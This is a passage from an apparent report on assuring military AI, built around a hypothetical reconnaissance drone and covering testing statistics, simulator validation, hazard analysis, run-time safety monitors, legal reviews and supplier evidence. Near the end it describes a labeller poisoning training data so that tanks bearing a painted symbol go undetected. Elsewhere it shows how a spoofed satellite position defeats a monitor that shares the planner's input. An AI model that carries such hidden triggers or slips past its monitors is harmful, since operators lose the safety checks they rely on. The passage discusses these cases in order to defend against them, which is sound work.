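Even conscientious testers have trouble sampling realistic missions. Test ranges close in poor weather, safety officers cancel flights that look risky, and crews learn the routes, all of which make the test missions easier than real ones. The number of missions needed also depends on how reliably the oracle detects failures. If the range's instruments fail to record one dangerous failure in five, the drone has to fly 3,744 missions with no recorded failure, instead of 2,995, to support the same claim.

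An unchanged system means the same trained model on the same hardware. Retraining breaks this assumption even on the same data, because training involves chance and can produce a different model each time. If a unit flies 600 missions between monthly updates without a failure, that supports only a claim of fewer than about 5 failures per 1,000 missions.

A more basic objection is that machine learning may not have a failure rate in the usual sense. The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook that software does not wear out, and that errors in a learned model's outputs are unpredictable in timing and size. This is a good reason not to use a formula devised for worn bearings. It matters less for the calculation above, which does not depend on why the drone fails or assume smooth behaviour between tested points. If testers draw missions at random from those the unit will fly, they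 can estimate the share that ends in failure, whatever the causes.

Random missions cannot show how the drone behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. A pattern of lights that crashes the drone may occur by accident once in a million flights, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every night. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods. For the worst case, testers search for failures, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. The Department of Defense manual likewise requires that live-fire testing, which examines whether systems can survive attack, include attempts to deceive an AI system or poison its data. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers looked, and a failure rate cannot be calculated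 from the number of attempts.

### Simulated missions

A simulator can run 35,940 missions over a weekend and simulate crashes without breaking anything, so the Department of Defense expects test plans to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. The results count only after the simulator has been verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that it works as its designers intended. Validation checks that it represents the real world closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for a specific use, so accreditation for light wind does not automatically cover gusts among trees.

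To validate the drone's simulator, testers would compare its predictions with the results of real flights that its designers have not used. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will stray more than 1 metre from its path on 5 per cent of missions. In 60 real flights, the testers should see this about three times. If they see it nine times, the simulator is probably wrong, because nine or more would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the prediction were right. They would make similar comparisons for the drone's speed estimates and battery use, at several wind speeds. DOT&E also calls for rigorous statistical comparison of simulated predictions with physical tests.

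A simulator's estimate of a rare failure rate is much harder to validate. If the simulator shows 200 dangerous failures in a million missions, the simulated failure rate is very close to 0.2 per 1,000. Sixty real flights without a failure are consistent with that rate, but also with a real rate as high as 49 per 1,000. Running more simulated missions would not narrow that range, so the testers have to argue that the simulator correctly models causes of failure such as drift and late images, and that it leaves out no important cause.

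That last condition is the weak point for learned systems. The Department of Defense warns that a model may respond to features of the real environment that the simulator's designers left out because people consider them irrelevant. Small errors in the timing of sensor data can also change the result. The most faithful simulations run the drone's actual software in real time on its intended processor, which requires the government to have bought the rights to that software. Even then, no validation method covers operating conditions for which there are no live data and in which the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

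The guidebook quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on a sensible way to divide testing between simulation and real flights. Testers explore thousands of cases in simulation, then fly real missions at the extremes to see whether the drone behaves as predicted. They use each surprise to improve the simulator and decide what to test next. This makes good use of scarce flights, but testers cannot simply add those flights to the 2,995, because flights chosen because they looked difficult are not a random sample of service missions.

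Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating these like junior doctors. The armed forces would first field the least risky function under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with more authority. An operator could fly a reconnaissance drone by hand while its planner chose routes in the background for testers to examine later. This would show testers how the planner behaves in realistic situations, at little extra risk. But they would still not know whether the drone could have followed those routes in that day's wind, because the recordings would contain only the planner's choices.

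## Evidence from the system's design and development

Design evidence can sometimes rule out a failure that would take thousands of flights to measure. It usually depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, which testers then have to check.

### Hazard analysis

The usual American method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Analysts study the design, the intended use, the environment, the operators and accident records from similar systems, and list the hazards they find. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, then choose a remedy. In order of preference, they can design the hazard out, change the design to reduce the risk, add a device that interrupts an accident, add a warning, or rely on training and written procedures. The team logs each hazard in a tracking system, with its remedy, the check that the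 remedy works and the acceptance of any remaining risk, and this log is the evidence that goes into the package.

For the reconnaissance drone, severity depends on where it comes down. The standard rates the loss of a $50,000 drone in an empty field as "negligible" and the death of a bystander as "catastrophic". Suppose each drone flies 500 missions in its life, with one dangerous failure per 1,000 missions, and one in 1,000 of those failures kills somebody. A given drone then has about a 0.05 per cent chance of ever killing someone. A team might call that "remote", and the standard rates a remote chance of death as a "serious" risk, the second highest of its four levels.

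The log is evidence that the team has dealt with the hazards it found, but it is little evidence about those the team missed. Analysts can easily miss hazards in which nothing breaks. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that comes in to land with little fuel. Its software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude, classes the wind as too strong and aborts the landing. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so they expect the aircraft to land without an order and don't give one. The aircraft may run out of fuel even though every part worked as designed.

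Bowers and Thomas found this hazard with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts take each command in turn and ask what harm could follow if a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. They then look for what might cause each of these errors. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from a US Army aviation safety office, Mutuel (2024) recommends STPA as a supplement to older methods but does not consider it a complete solution. STPA's results depend heavily on who takes part, because engineers alone may not know what operators do when they are short of fuel.

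### Extra rigour for software

MIL-STD-882E treats software differently from hardware, because analysts can rarely work out the probability that a single software function will fail. They combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, and software with an index of 1 needs the most work:

| The software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
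|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no assured way to intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs another controller to complete its commands, with redundant safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Informs operators, who can avoid an accident without acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

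At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. If a team skips required work at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk.

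The drone's learned route planner steers the aircraft by itself, so if a crash could kill someone, the planner's index is 1. Adding one independent safeguard moves the planner down a row in the table but leaves the index at 1. The team still has to analyse the planner's code, the task that reveals least about a neural network. Doing so would satisfy the standard, but the risk owner would learn very little from it. Smith also points out that the table of tasks does not specify what evidence each task should produce. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the analyses themselves rather than accept the index as a summary of them.

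MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on machine learning, as Green noted while a revision was under way. The standard's only change since 2012 came in September 2023 and concerned civilian harm, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but that a new edition, 882F, still needed approval. Mutuel lists AI among the topics planned for 882F. An Air Force safety supplement of 1 May 2026 (Department of the Air Force, 2026) still refers to 882E, so for now programmes have to adapt the old rules themselves.

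### The British notice on AI in aircraft

The UK's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has identified the same difficulty. Its guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) finds that AI differs from traditional software especially in its "low-level requirements and their verification".

In conventional aviation software, engineers break a broad requirement into small ones that a programmer can turn directly into code. "Return safely" might become "if the battery falls below 20 per cent, set a course for home". A reviewer can check the code against that requirement, and can also trace each line back to a requirement to find code that has no stated purpose. A team can give the drone's landing model a broad requirement, such as finding 90 per cent of blocked landing spots, but cannot break it down into requirements for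 each of the network's millions of numerical weights, because training set the weights and nobody wrote down a purpose for any individual one.

More testing does not fill the gap, and the regulator does not regard it as a substitute for assurance during development. Yet much of that assurance normally comes from checking low-level requirements. The regulator says it cannot yet prescribe a way round the problem without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit the damage from the AI's mistakes. It suggests safety monitors built by traditional methods and, for some uncrewed aircraft, also manual overrides and "kill" switches. It also recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, because a system that keeps adapting would be even harder to certify.

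The notice is advice and does not ban AI from flight controls. It recommends performance targets and a safety case that states how uncertain any estimate of the AI's risk is. Its preferred remedy, a monitor, works best where engineers can define the danger simply, such as flying too low. A monitor for the vehicle-marking software would have to recognise an ambulance, which is the task that led the designers to use machine learning.

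### Data cards and model cards

Records of the training data make up for some of the missing requirements, because the data shape what a model learns. A data card should list where and when each group of examples was collected, which sensor recorded them, who labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed and what the collectors left out. The card supports the claim that the data match the defined use. For the landing model, it might show that the 100 test images of blocked spots contain only five different obstacles, each filmed from 20 angles. The model's 90 per cent recall would then be much weaker evidence than it looked, because the obstacle on the next mission will probably differ from those five.

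A model card lists the model's intended use, training data, results under different conditions and known weaknesses. It helps a reviewer spot a claim that goes beyond what the developers consider safe. Suppliers of general-purpose models publish longer "system cards", which a buyer has to treat as the supplier's own account.

Both kinds of card are only as accurate as the records behind them. A developer who does not know that the labellers misread camouflage netting cannot put it on the card. Werner (2025), in a presentation on the US Army's armaments centre, lists the need for new methods to analyse and certify training data among the challenges of AI, so a signature on a data card does not yet mean that the data were inspected by an established method. Cards also go out of date. Mutuel lists limits on "pruning" (removing parts of a trained network) among the areas of safety concern. If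 engineers prune the landing model after writing its card, the card will still show the results for the unpruned model.

### Formal verification

Formal verification gives the strongest kind of design evidence, but only for a narrow claim. Engineers write a mathematical specification, model the component and its surroundings, and prove that the component meets the specification for every input the model allows. A test of the drone's low-battery rule might try 50 battery levels, while a proof covers every level in the model. The package should contain the specification, the assumptions and the proof, preferably in a form that a computer can check.

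A correct proof can still mislead if the specification omits something or the real machine does not match the model. The battery rule might be proved correct and still fail because the gauge reads 30 per cent when the true level is 10.

Learned components are hard to verify formally, mainly because engineers cannot fully specify what they should do. Engineers can prove some facts about a neural network, for example that small changes to certain inputs will not change its output. But they have no mathematical definition of a blocked landing spot in terms of pixels, so they cannot formally state the property they most want to prove, that the network identifies blocked spots correctly. Cost is a separate obstacle. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that formally verifying an autopilot without a certified development history can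 be prohibitively expensive.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the system while it operates, and a backup controller takes over when the system approaches a limit. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead of having to prove anything about the learned component. Part of the safety claim then depends on the monitor and the backup.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit, because a fast aircraft can be inside its permitted area and already unable to turn in time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that deals with this by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now. Let *h* be the distance to the limit, which is negative once the aircraft has crossed it, and let *x*(*t*) be the aircraft's predicted state after *t* seconds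 of the manoeuvre. The safety margin is

*m* = min { *b*(*x*(*T*)), smallest *h*(*x*(*t*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* }.

In the first term, *b* is zero or more if the aircraft ends up in a state where the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The second term checks whether the aircraft stays within the limit throughout the manoeuvre. If *m* is zero or more, the aircraft can still get to safety.

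Older monitors switch abruptly to the backup. Guardrails mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, *m*)).

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. λ rises from close to 0 far from the limit, where the pilot, human or AI, has almost full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues give a theorem that if an aircraft's margin starts at zero or above, it will never fall below zero, whatever the pilot tries to do. The theorem holds for the equations that describe the aircraft, which here leave out wind.

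### The drone's collision risk

Suppose surveyors mark out a corridor with no obstacles in it, and engineers store its edges in the drone's monitor. If the drone gets too close to an edge, the monitor overrides the planner, brakes and holds the drone in a hover. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vr* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*,

where *v* is the speed towards the edge, *r* the delay before braking starts, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* an allowance for drift and position error. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and an allowance of 1 metre, *d* is 5 + 12.5 + 1 = 18.5 metres.

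Engineers can prove that, if those figures hold, a drone that always brakes at this distance will stop inside the corridor, however bad the planner's route. Testers can then concentrate on measuring delay, braking and drift, which is far quicker than waiting for rare crashes. They also learn when the proof stops applying. For example, if strong wind cuts the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared and increases drift to 8 metres, the drone needs 33 metres, and a monitor set for light wind would act 14.5 metres too late.

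The effect on the failure rate depends on how often the planner needs correcting. Suppose it would leave the corridor on 1 mission in 50, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 100. There would then be 0.2 excursions per 1,000 missions, so the developers' claim would still allow 0.8 other dangerous failures per 1,000. Testers could support the monitor's figure at the usual 95 per cent confidence if it stopped all of 299 attempts to leave the corridor. They can provoke these attempts, but the attempts would have to resemble the planner's real mistakes.

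This calculation does not hold if the planner and the monitor fail together. Suppose one excursion in ten happens because an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite position. If the monitor uses the same signal, it will place the drone inside the corridor and will not intervene. Those excursions alone come to 2 per 1,000 missions, twice the limit in the claim. The monitor therefore needs a separate source of position data, and the package needs evidence that the two sources do not share a weakness.

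However well it works, the monitor cannot stop the drone from hitting a mast put up after the survey or another drone in the corridor. It also cannot check whether the landing spot is clear, because the drone relies on its learned model for that. A laser rangefinder could provide an independent check but might miss a thin wire. Hovering is a safe response only while the battery lasts and nobody is shooting at the drone.

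The monitor can also cut missions short when it is working correctly. If it steps in on 1 mission in 50 and the drone then has to come home, the unit loses 2 per cent of its missions. Lazarus and colleagues expect recovery controllers to disrupt the mission in this way. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) add in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs tend to be too cautious and can, in principle, still let a system break its safety limits. A package should therefore report how often the monitor intervened as well as whether the drone stayed in its corridor.

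### Military flights with run-time protection

The best-documented military example is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In late 2022, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA let AI agents fly it, and in September 2023 it flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

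The system that protected the aircraft was much older than the AI. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, described the agents as "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight was rated low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

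That rating rested on an argument from design, since the agents had no record that could have justified it. The flights did test the agents, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports DARPA's statement that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft lacked real-world sensors and did not face uncooperative enemies or contested conditions. The flights are good evidence that an air force can try out unproven AI safely inside a well-understood envelope. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the agents would be in war, and a small drone has no safety pilot to take over.

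Guardrails flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, this time with a human pilot in place of the AI. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately pushed towards limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that hard manoeuvres put on aircraft and pilot. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues traced this to the aircraft's controls, which respond in a more complicated way than their simplified equations allow, although the mathematics was correct for those equations.

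The claim that Guardrails would restrain an AI pilot equally well therefore rests on the theorem. This inference is reasonable because the theorem hardly depends on who gives the commands, but the 14 successes could not establish it alone. Even if they were a random sample of dangerous situations, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent. The work on Guardrails also left avoiding other aircraft for future research. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance with position limits and tested its method with a neural network flying the aircraft, but only in simulation.

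An uncrewed example is closer to the drone. In July 2023, learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large jet-powered drone. It had limits on the size of the agents' commands and an automatic cut-off if they exceeded speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could also disable them. Before the flight, Bowers and Thomas applied STPA on the assumption that the AI "could do anything at any time". They found three weaknesses in the protection:

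- The command limits checked each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- The team could not easily change the cut-off's speed and altitude limits, so it could test the cut-off only by flying up to the real ones.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the agent was in control, because "autonomy mode" could be on when it wasn't.

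Testers could work around some of these problems with procedures, but the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas judged the protection effective but imperfect, and recommended doing the analysis during design. Their work shows why an assurance package needs a separate hazard analysis of the monitor. A proof that each command stays within its limit would have been true of the XQ-58A but would have missed the first weakness.

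### Configuration records

The X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights but left the core safety trips unchanged. A result from the third flight might therefore be weak evidence about the agent on the twentieth, while the safety trips' long record still counted as evidence. Reviewers need configuration records of exactly what flew each time to tell which earlier results still apply.

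For the drone, such a record should identify the trained weights, the surrounding code, the training data, the processor, the sensors and the monitor's settings. Engineers can compute a cryptographic hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes on a fielded drone match those in the test report, the drone has the software that the testers flew. MIL-STD-882E also requires developers to give the government the configuration behind each risk acceptance, which the government must keep for the life of the system.

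These records support only the claim that two systems are the same. If the systems differ, somebody has to work out whether the difference matters. Small changes can be the most dangerous because they look harmless. If a technician changed the braking figure in the drone's monitor from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, the monitor would wait until the drone was 14.3 metres from the edge of the corridor before intervening. The drone would still need 18.5 metres to stop, so it could overshoot the edge by about 4 metres, even though the planner, the monitor's code and the proof were unchanged.

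## Evidence of compliance with law, policy and security rules

A compliance record shows that somebody checked a drone, its software or its users against a rule and judged that they met it. The rule may come from a treaty, a Pentagon directive, a security standard or a contract. A signed record is good evidence that the check took place, but it supports a claim about reliability or safety only if meeting the rule makes failure less likely.

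Some rules clearly have that effect. Requiring operators to pass a test on the drone's emergency controls will probably prevent some crashes. Requiring the software licence to be on file prevents none, though a buyer has other good reasons to insist on it. Many rules fall in between. Encrypting the control link, for example, makes a hijacking less likely but does not protect the drone from wind. For each record, a reviewer should ask which failures the rule prevents and whether anyone has measured the effect.

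### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The UK has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its own policy requires similar reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the legal review of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

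Government lawyers usually carry out the review. Among other things, they ask whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. The answer depends mostly on physical design for a rifle, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets it depends on how well a model can tell a tank from an ambulance, so the lawyers need test results. Suppose an army arms the reconnaissance drone so that it searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them. If the model mistook 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for armoured ones in tests over open country, the lawyers might approve the weapon for use only there.

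The lawyers' approval adds a legal judgement to the package and a new limit on the defined use, but no new evidence about the error rate, because they took that figure from the testers. A package that cites both the test report and the legal review as support for the drone's accuracy counts the same test twice. If a later test finds 1 mistake in 100, the legal conclusion is also in doubt.

The review also does not establish whether a particular attack is lawful. A commander can use an approved weapon unlawfully, for example by sending it to attack a target when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

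### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some American weapons need a further review by senior officials. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The original reconnaissance drone plans its own route but is outside the directive because it is unarmed. The armed version would need approval before formal development and again before fielding.

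The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that:

- demonstrations have shown that the system, its procedures and its training let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force;
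- protections against accidents, tampering and cyberattack are in place, and somebody monitors changes in the environment, data and use that could cause failures;
- testers have assessed reliability and performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour;
- training and doctrine explain what the system can and cannot do;
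- trained operators can understand the system, see its status and switch functions on and off;
- the use of AI will be consistent with the department's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed their review.

This covers far more than any single certificate, but it sets no numerical standard. The officials must verify that testers assessed reliability, but they decide what result is good enough. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives. The package therefore needs both the approval and the test results behind it.

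The standard for human control, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as open. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers every kind of weapon, but an approval will mean little to a later reader unless the package records what level of control the officials accepted.

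According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how many proposals the officials have rejected or whether the weapons they approve fail less often than others.

#### Exemptions, waivers and changes

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects are also exempt. The exemption extends to some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles.

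An exemption record shows how officials classified the weapon, but that classification may depend on assumptions about the battle. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the tanks individually, because the operator selected a formation that no longer exists. If the swarm is exempt because it was classified as semi-autonomous, the package should state what the drones do in this case and contain evidence that they do it.

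The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so the weapon's package should still include evidence of both.

Even after approval, the armed drone would need a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures took it outside the approved scope. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that a change in the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require more testing.

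The directive is due to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No new text had been widely reported by early December, so a team that cites the directive should check which version is in force. A Senate defence bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Incident reports could begin to show whether the reviews work.

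### Cybersecurity authorisation

In the United States, a designated official authorises a military information system to operate. The official reviews the system's security controls, the assessors' findings and the plan for fixing known weaknesses, then decides whether the remaining security risk is acceptable. An authorised system may therefore still have known weaknesses, and the list of them is often more useful to the risk owner than the authorisation itself.

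For the drone, the authorisation supports the claim that an enemy will find it hard to take over the control link or replace the software. It may not cover deceptive inputs, which penetration testers can miss, so a reviewer has to check whether the assessors looked for them. The reviewer should also check which parts of the system the authorisation covers. If a supplier runs its model on an authorised cloud service, the service's controls protect the model from some intruders, but perhaps nobody has examined the model itself.

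Security fixes can also weaken the evidence of reliability. When engineers discover a serious vulnerability, they need to patch the drone quickly, but the patched software is no longer exactly what the testers flew. The package should specify in advance which tests engineers must repeat after an urgent patch.

### Ethical risk assessment

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023, helps project teams find and reduce risks under the department's ethical principles. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes the six activities in the toolkit's "SHIELD" assessment: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. A companion guide helps teams identify sources of risk. For each question or task, a matrix shows who is responsible, who is accountable, and who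 should support, advise or be kept informed, so the programme manager does not have to know all the answers or track down the experts who do.

The assessment centres on "statements of concern", which are short factual descriptions of risks. For the vehicle-marking software, one might read, "The training images contain few ambulances, so the software may mark an ambulance as an armoured carrier." The team could collect more images of ambulances, retrain the model, test it again and log these steps. After fielding the software, the team could watch for the same mistake.

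Suppose the software marked 8 of 100 ambulances as armoured carriers before this work and 2 of 100 afterwards. The second result is evidence of how often the software still makes the mistake, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The statement of concern and the log show only that the team noticed the danger and acted on it. They are still useful because a reviewer can compare the statements with the hazard log. If the ambulance problem appears in only one of them, the two groups have probably not talked to each other, and there may be more such gaps.

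The Toolkit lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source, and the CDAO states that listing a tool is not an endorsement. The reliability of a score therefore depends on the tool and how the team used it. The CDAO called this version a "minimum viable product" and planned to keep improving it, but the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy has since ordered changes to existing guidance.

The CDAO also argues that responsible AI makes forces more effective because it helps troops trust their systems, but this is true only if that trust is warranted.

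### Operator training records

Under Directive 3000.09, the military services certify that operators have learned an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon's capabilities and the doctrine and tactics for using it. They must also review the training periodically so that it explains the system's limits in realistic conditions. Records of these certifications and reviews matter to a safety claim whenever a person is expected to catch the system's mistakes.

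The value of a training record depends on how many failures training prevents. Suppose the reconnaissance drone has 2 dangerous failures per 1,000 missions with untrained operators, that operators' mistakes cause 1.2 of them, and that training prevents two-thirds of those mistakes' failures. With a trained operator on every mission, the rate falls to 1.2 per 1,000, which is still above the developers' claim of fewer than 1. If only three missions in four have a trained operator, the rate is 1.4.

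The certificates provide only one number in this calculation, the share of missions with a trained operator. The others have to come from trials or accident records. The certificates also need to match the software version, because an operator who learned that the drone hovers when it loses its signal may react wrongly if an update makes it fly home instead.

NSPM-11 ordered a general AI curriculum for national security staff. The curriculum may help operators ask better questions, but completing it is very weak evidence that someone can land a particular drone in an emergency.

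### Evidence from suppliers

Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, which may keep the model and its training data secret. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a method for dealing with this secrecy. They wrote the paper for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and academia and holding a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The method was meant for national security bodies, but military buyers face much the same problem.

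Their method centres on a system card that the buyer and the supplier ideally complete together. It covers the whole product, including the user interface and any safeguards around the model, and has six parts:

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | The system's purpose and version, who fills in the card and who reviews it |
| Mission and law | Permitted and prohibited uses, alternatives without AI, and the legal basis |
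| Supply chain | Who carried out each stage, and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from |
| Performance and security | Test results, the reasons for choosing each measure, security evidence and remaining weaknesses |
| Ethics | How the team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Updates | Plans for monitoring and further assessment |

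The buyer alone completes the part on mission and law. For the vehicle-marking software, the supplier would identify who collected and labelled the images, name a contact at each organisation, and link to the full datasets if possible. It would also report precision and recall at several model settings, how the model performs on unfamiliar images, and how often incidents have occurred in use.

Powell and Oswald want the card to separate claims from evidence, because existing model cards usually mix them. A government official told them that people could "just write down an opinion on the model card". They also object that OpenAI's long, free-form system card for GPT-4 makes it hard for readers to see what is missing. Fixed headings make gaps obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook for AI practitioners includes templates, which can help in the same way, although a supplier could still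 fill in either format with sales talk.

Powell and Oswald also considered having suppliers draw a structured argument linking each claim to its evidence. They found that this puts more pressure on suppliers to support their claims, but that the diagrams are hard to complete, read and compare. They chose the card instead, and call the completed card the "assurance case". But a completed card can still lack an argument linking the evidence to the claim.

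Powell and Oswald propose a short list of approved techniques, with advice on choosing between them, to show suppliers what counts as evidence. Requiring the same tests of everyone would make products easier to compare, but the tests would suit some uses badly, especially when assessing qualities such as fairness. Letting suppliers choose freely would encourage them to pick the techniques that make their product look best.

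#### When the model and data are closed

A supplier may refuse to say where its data came from, perhaps to protect trade secrets or because of doubts about copyright. Powell and Oswald suggest that the buyer use the contract to require disclosure. For sensitive projects, the supplier can nominate someone with a security clearance to discuss the details. If this fails, the buyer completes as much of the card as it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

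The buyer can still test a closed model, and in most cases will need to, because the supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions of use. Suppose the supplier reports that its vehicle-marking software finds 95 per cent of vehicles. The army tests the software on images of 400 vehicles from the region where it will be used. The army has never published these images, so the supplier cannot have trained the model on them. The software finds 340 of the vehicles, or 85 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true figure for such images is probably between about 81 and 89 per cent. The supplier may have reported its own results honestly, but the army should use the 85 per cent figure in its package.

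Contracts can provide some protection against unannounced changes to an AI system. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause gives a supplier a strong reason to report updates, but it does not prove that the supplier has done so, and the buyer still needs a way to detect changes. Similarly, a warranty that the training data are lawful is weak evidence that they are, though it lets the buyer seek compensation if the warranty is false.

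Permission to use a model is also different from evidence that it works. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A company that has tested a model only on summarising documents could sign such a contract. The army would then be allowed to use the model to plan drone routes, but would have no more evidence that the routes were safe.

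### When compliance becomes paperwork

Critics of compliance evidence argue that it easily turns into form-filling. Some of the people Powell and Oswald interviewed also warned of "rubber-stamping" and a false sense of security, and some decision-makers avoid the word "assurance" for that reason. Other interviewees feared that assurance would slow purchasing and favour large companies, which can afford the staff to do it. One official noted that software can fill in model cards automatically, but that people then stop considering what else they should mention.

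A review that passes almost every system provides almost no evidence about the ones it approves. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a serious flaw, and the reviewers pass 95 per cent of the sound ones. If they also pass 90 per cent of the flawed ones, about 19 per cent of the approved systems are flawed, compared with 20 per cent before the review. If they pass only 30 per cent of the flawed ones, the share falls to about 7 per cent. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so the risk owner needs to know what the reviewers have rejected or sent back.

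Tests cannot settle some claims. Two models might give identical answers on every test even if one supplier had a legal right to its training images and the other had stolen them. Only records or an investigation could show the difference. Likewise, no accuracy score can establish that an agency has legal authority to collect the data it wants to analyse.

Records of where data came from can also help with dangers that tests are likely to miss. An enemy agent at a labelling company might label every tank that carries a certain painted symbol as a lorry. The trained model could then overlook enemy tanks with the symbol but still recognise all others. Testers who didn't know about the symbol would probably never try it. Records of who labelled which images would not prove that nobody had tampered with the labels, but they would help investigators decide which labellers and images to check.

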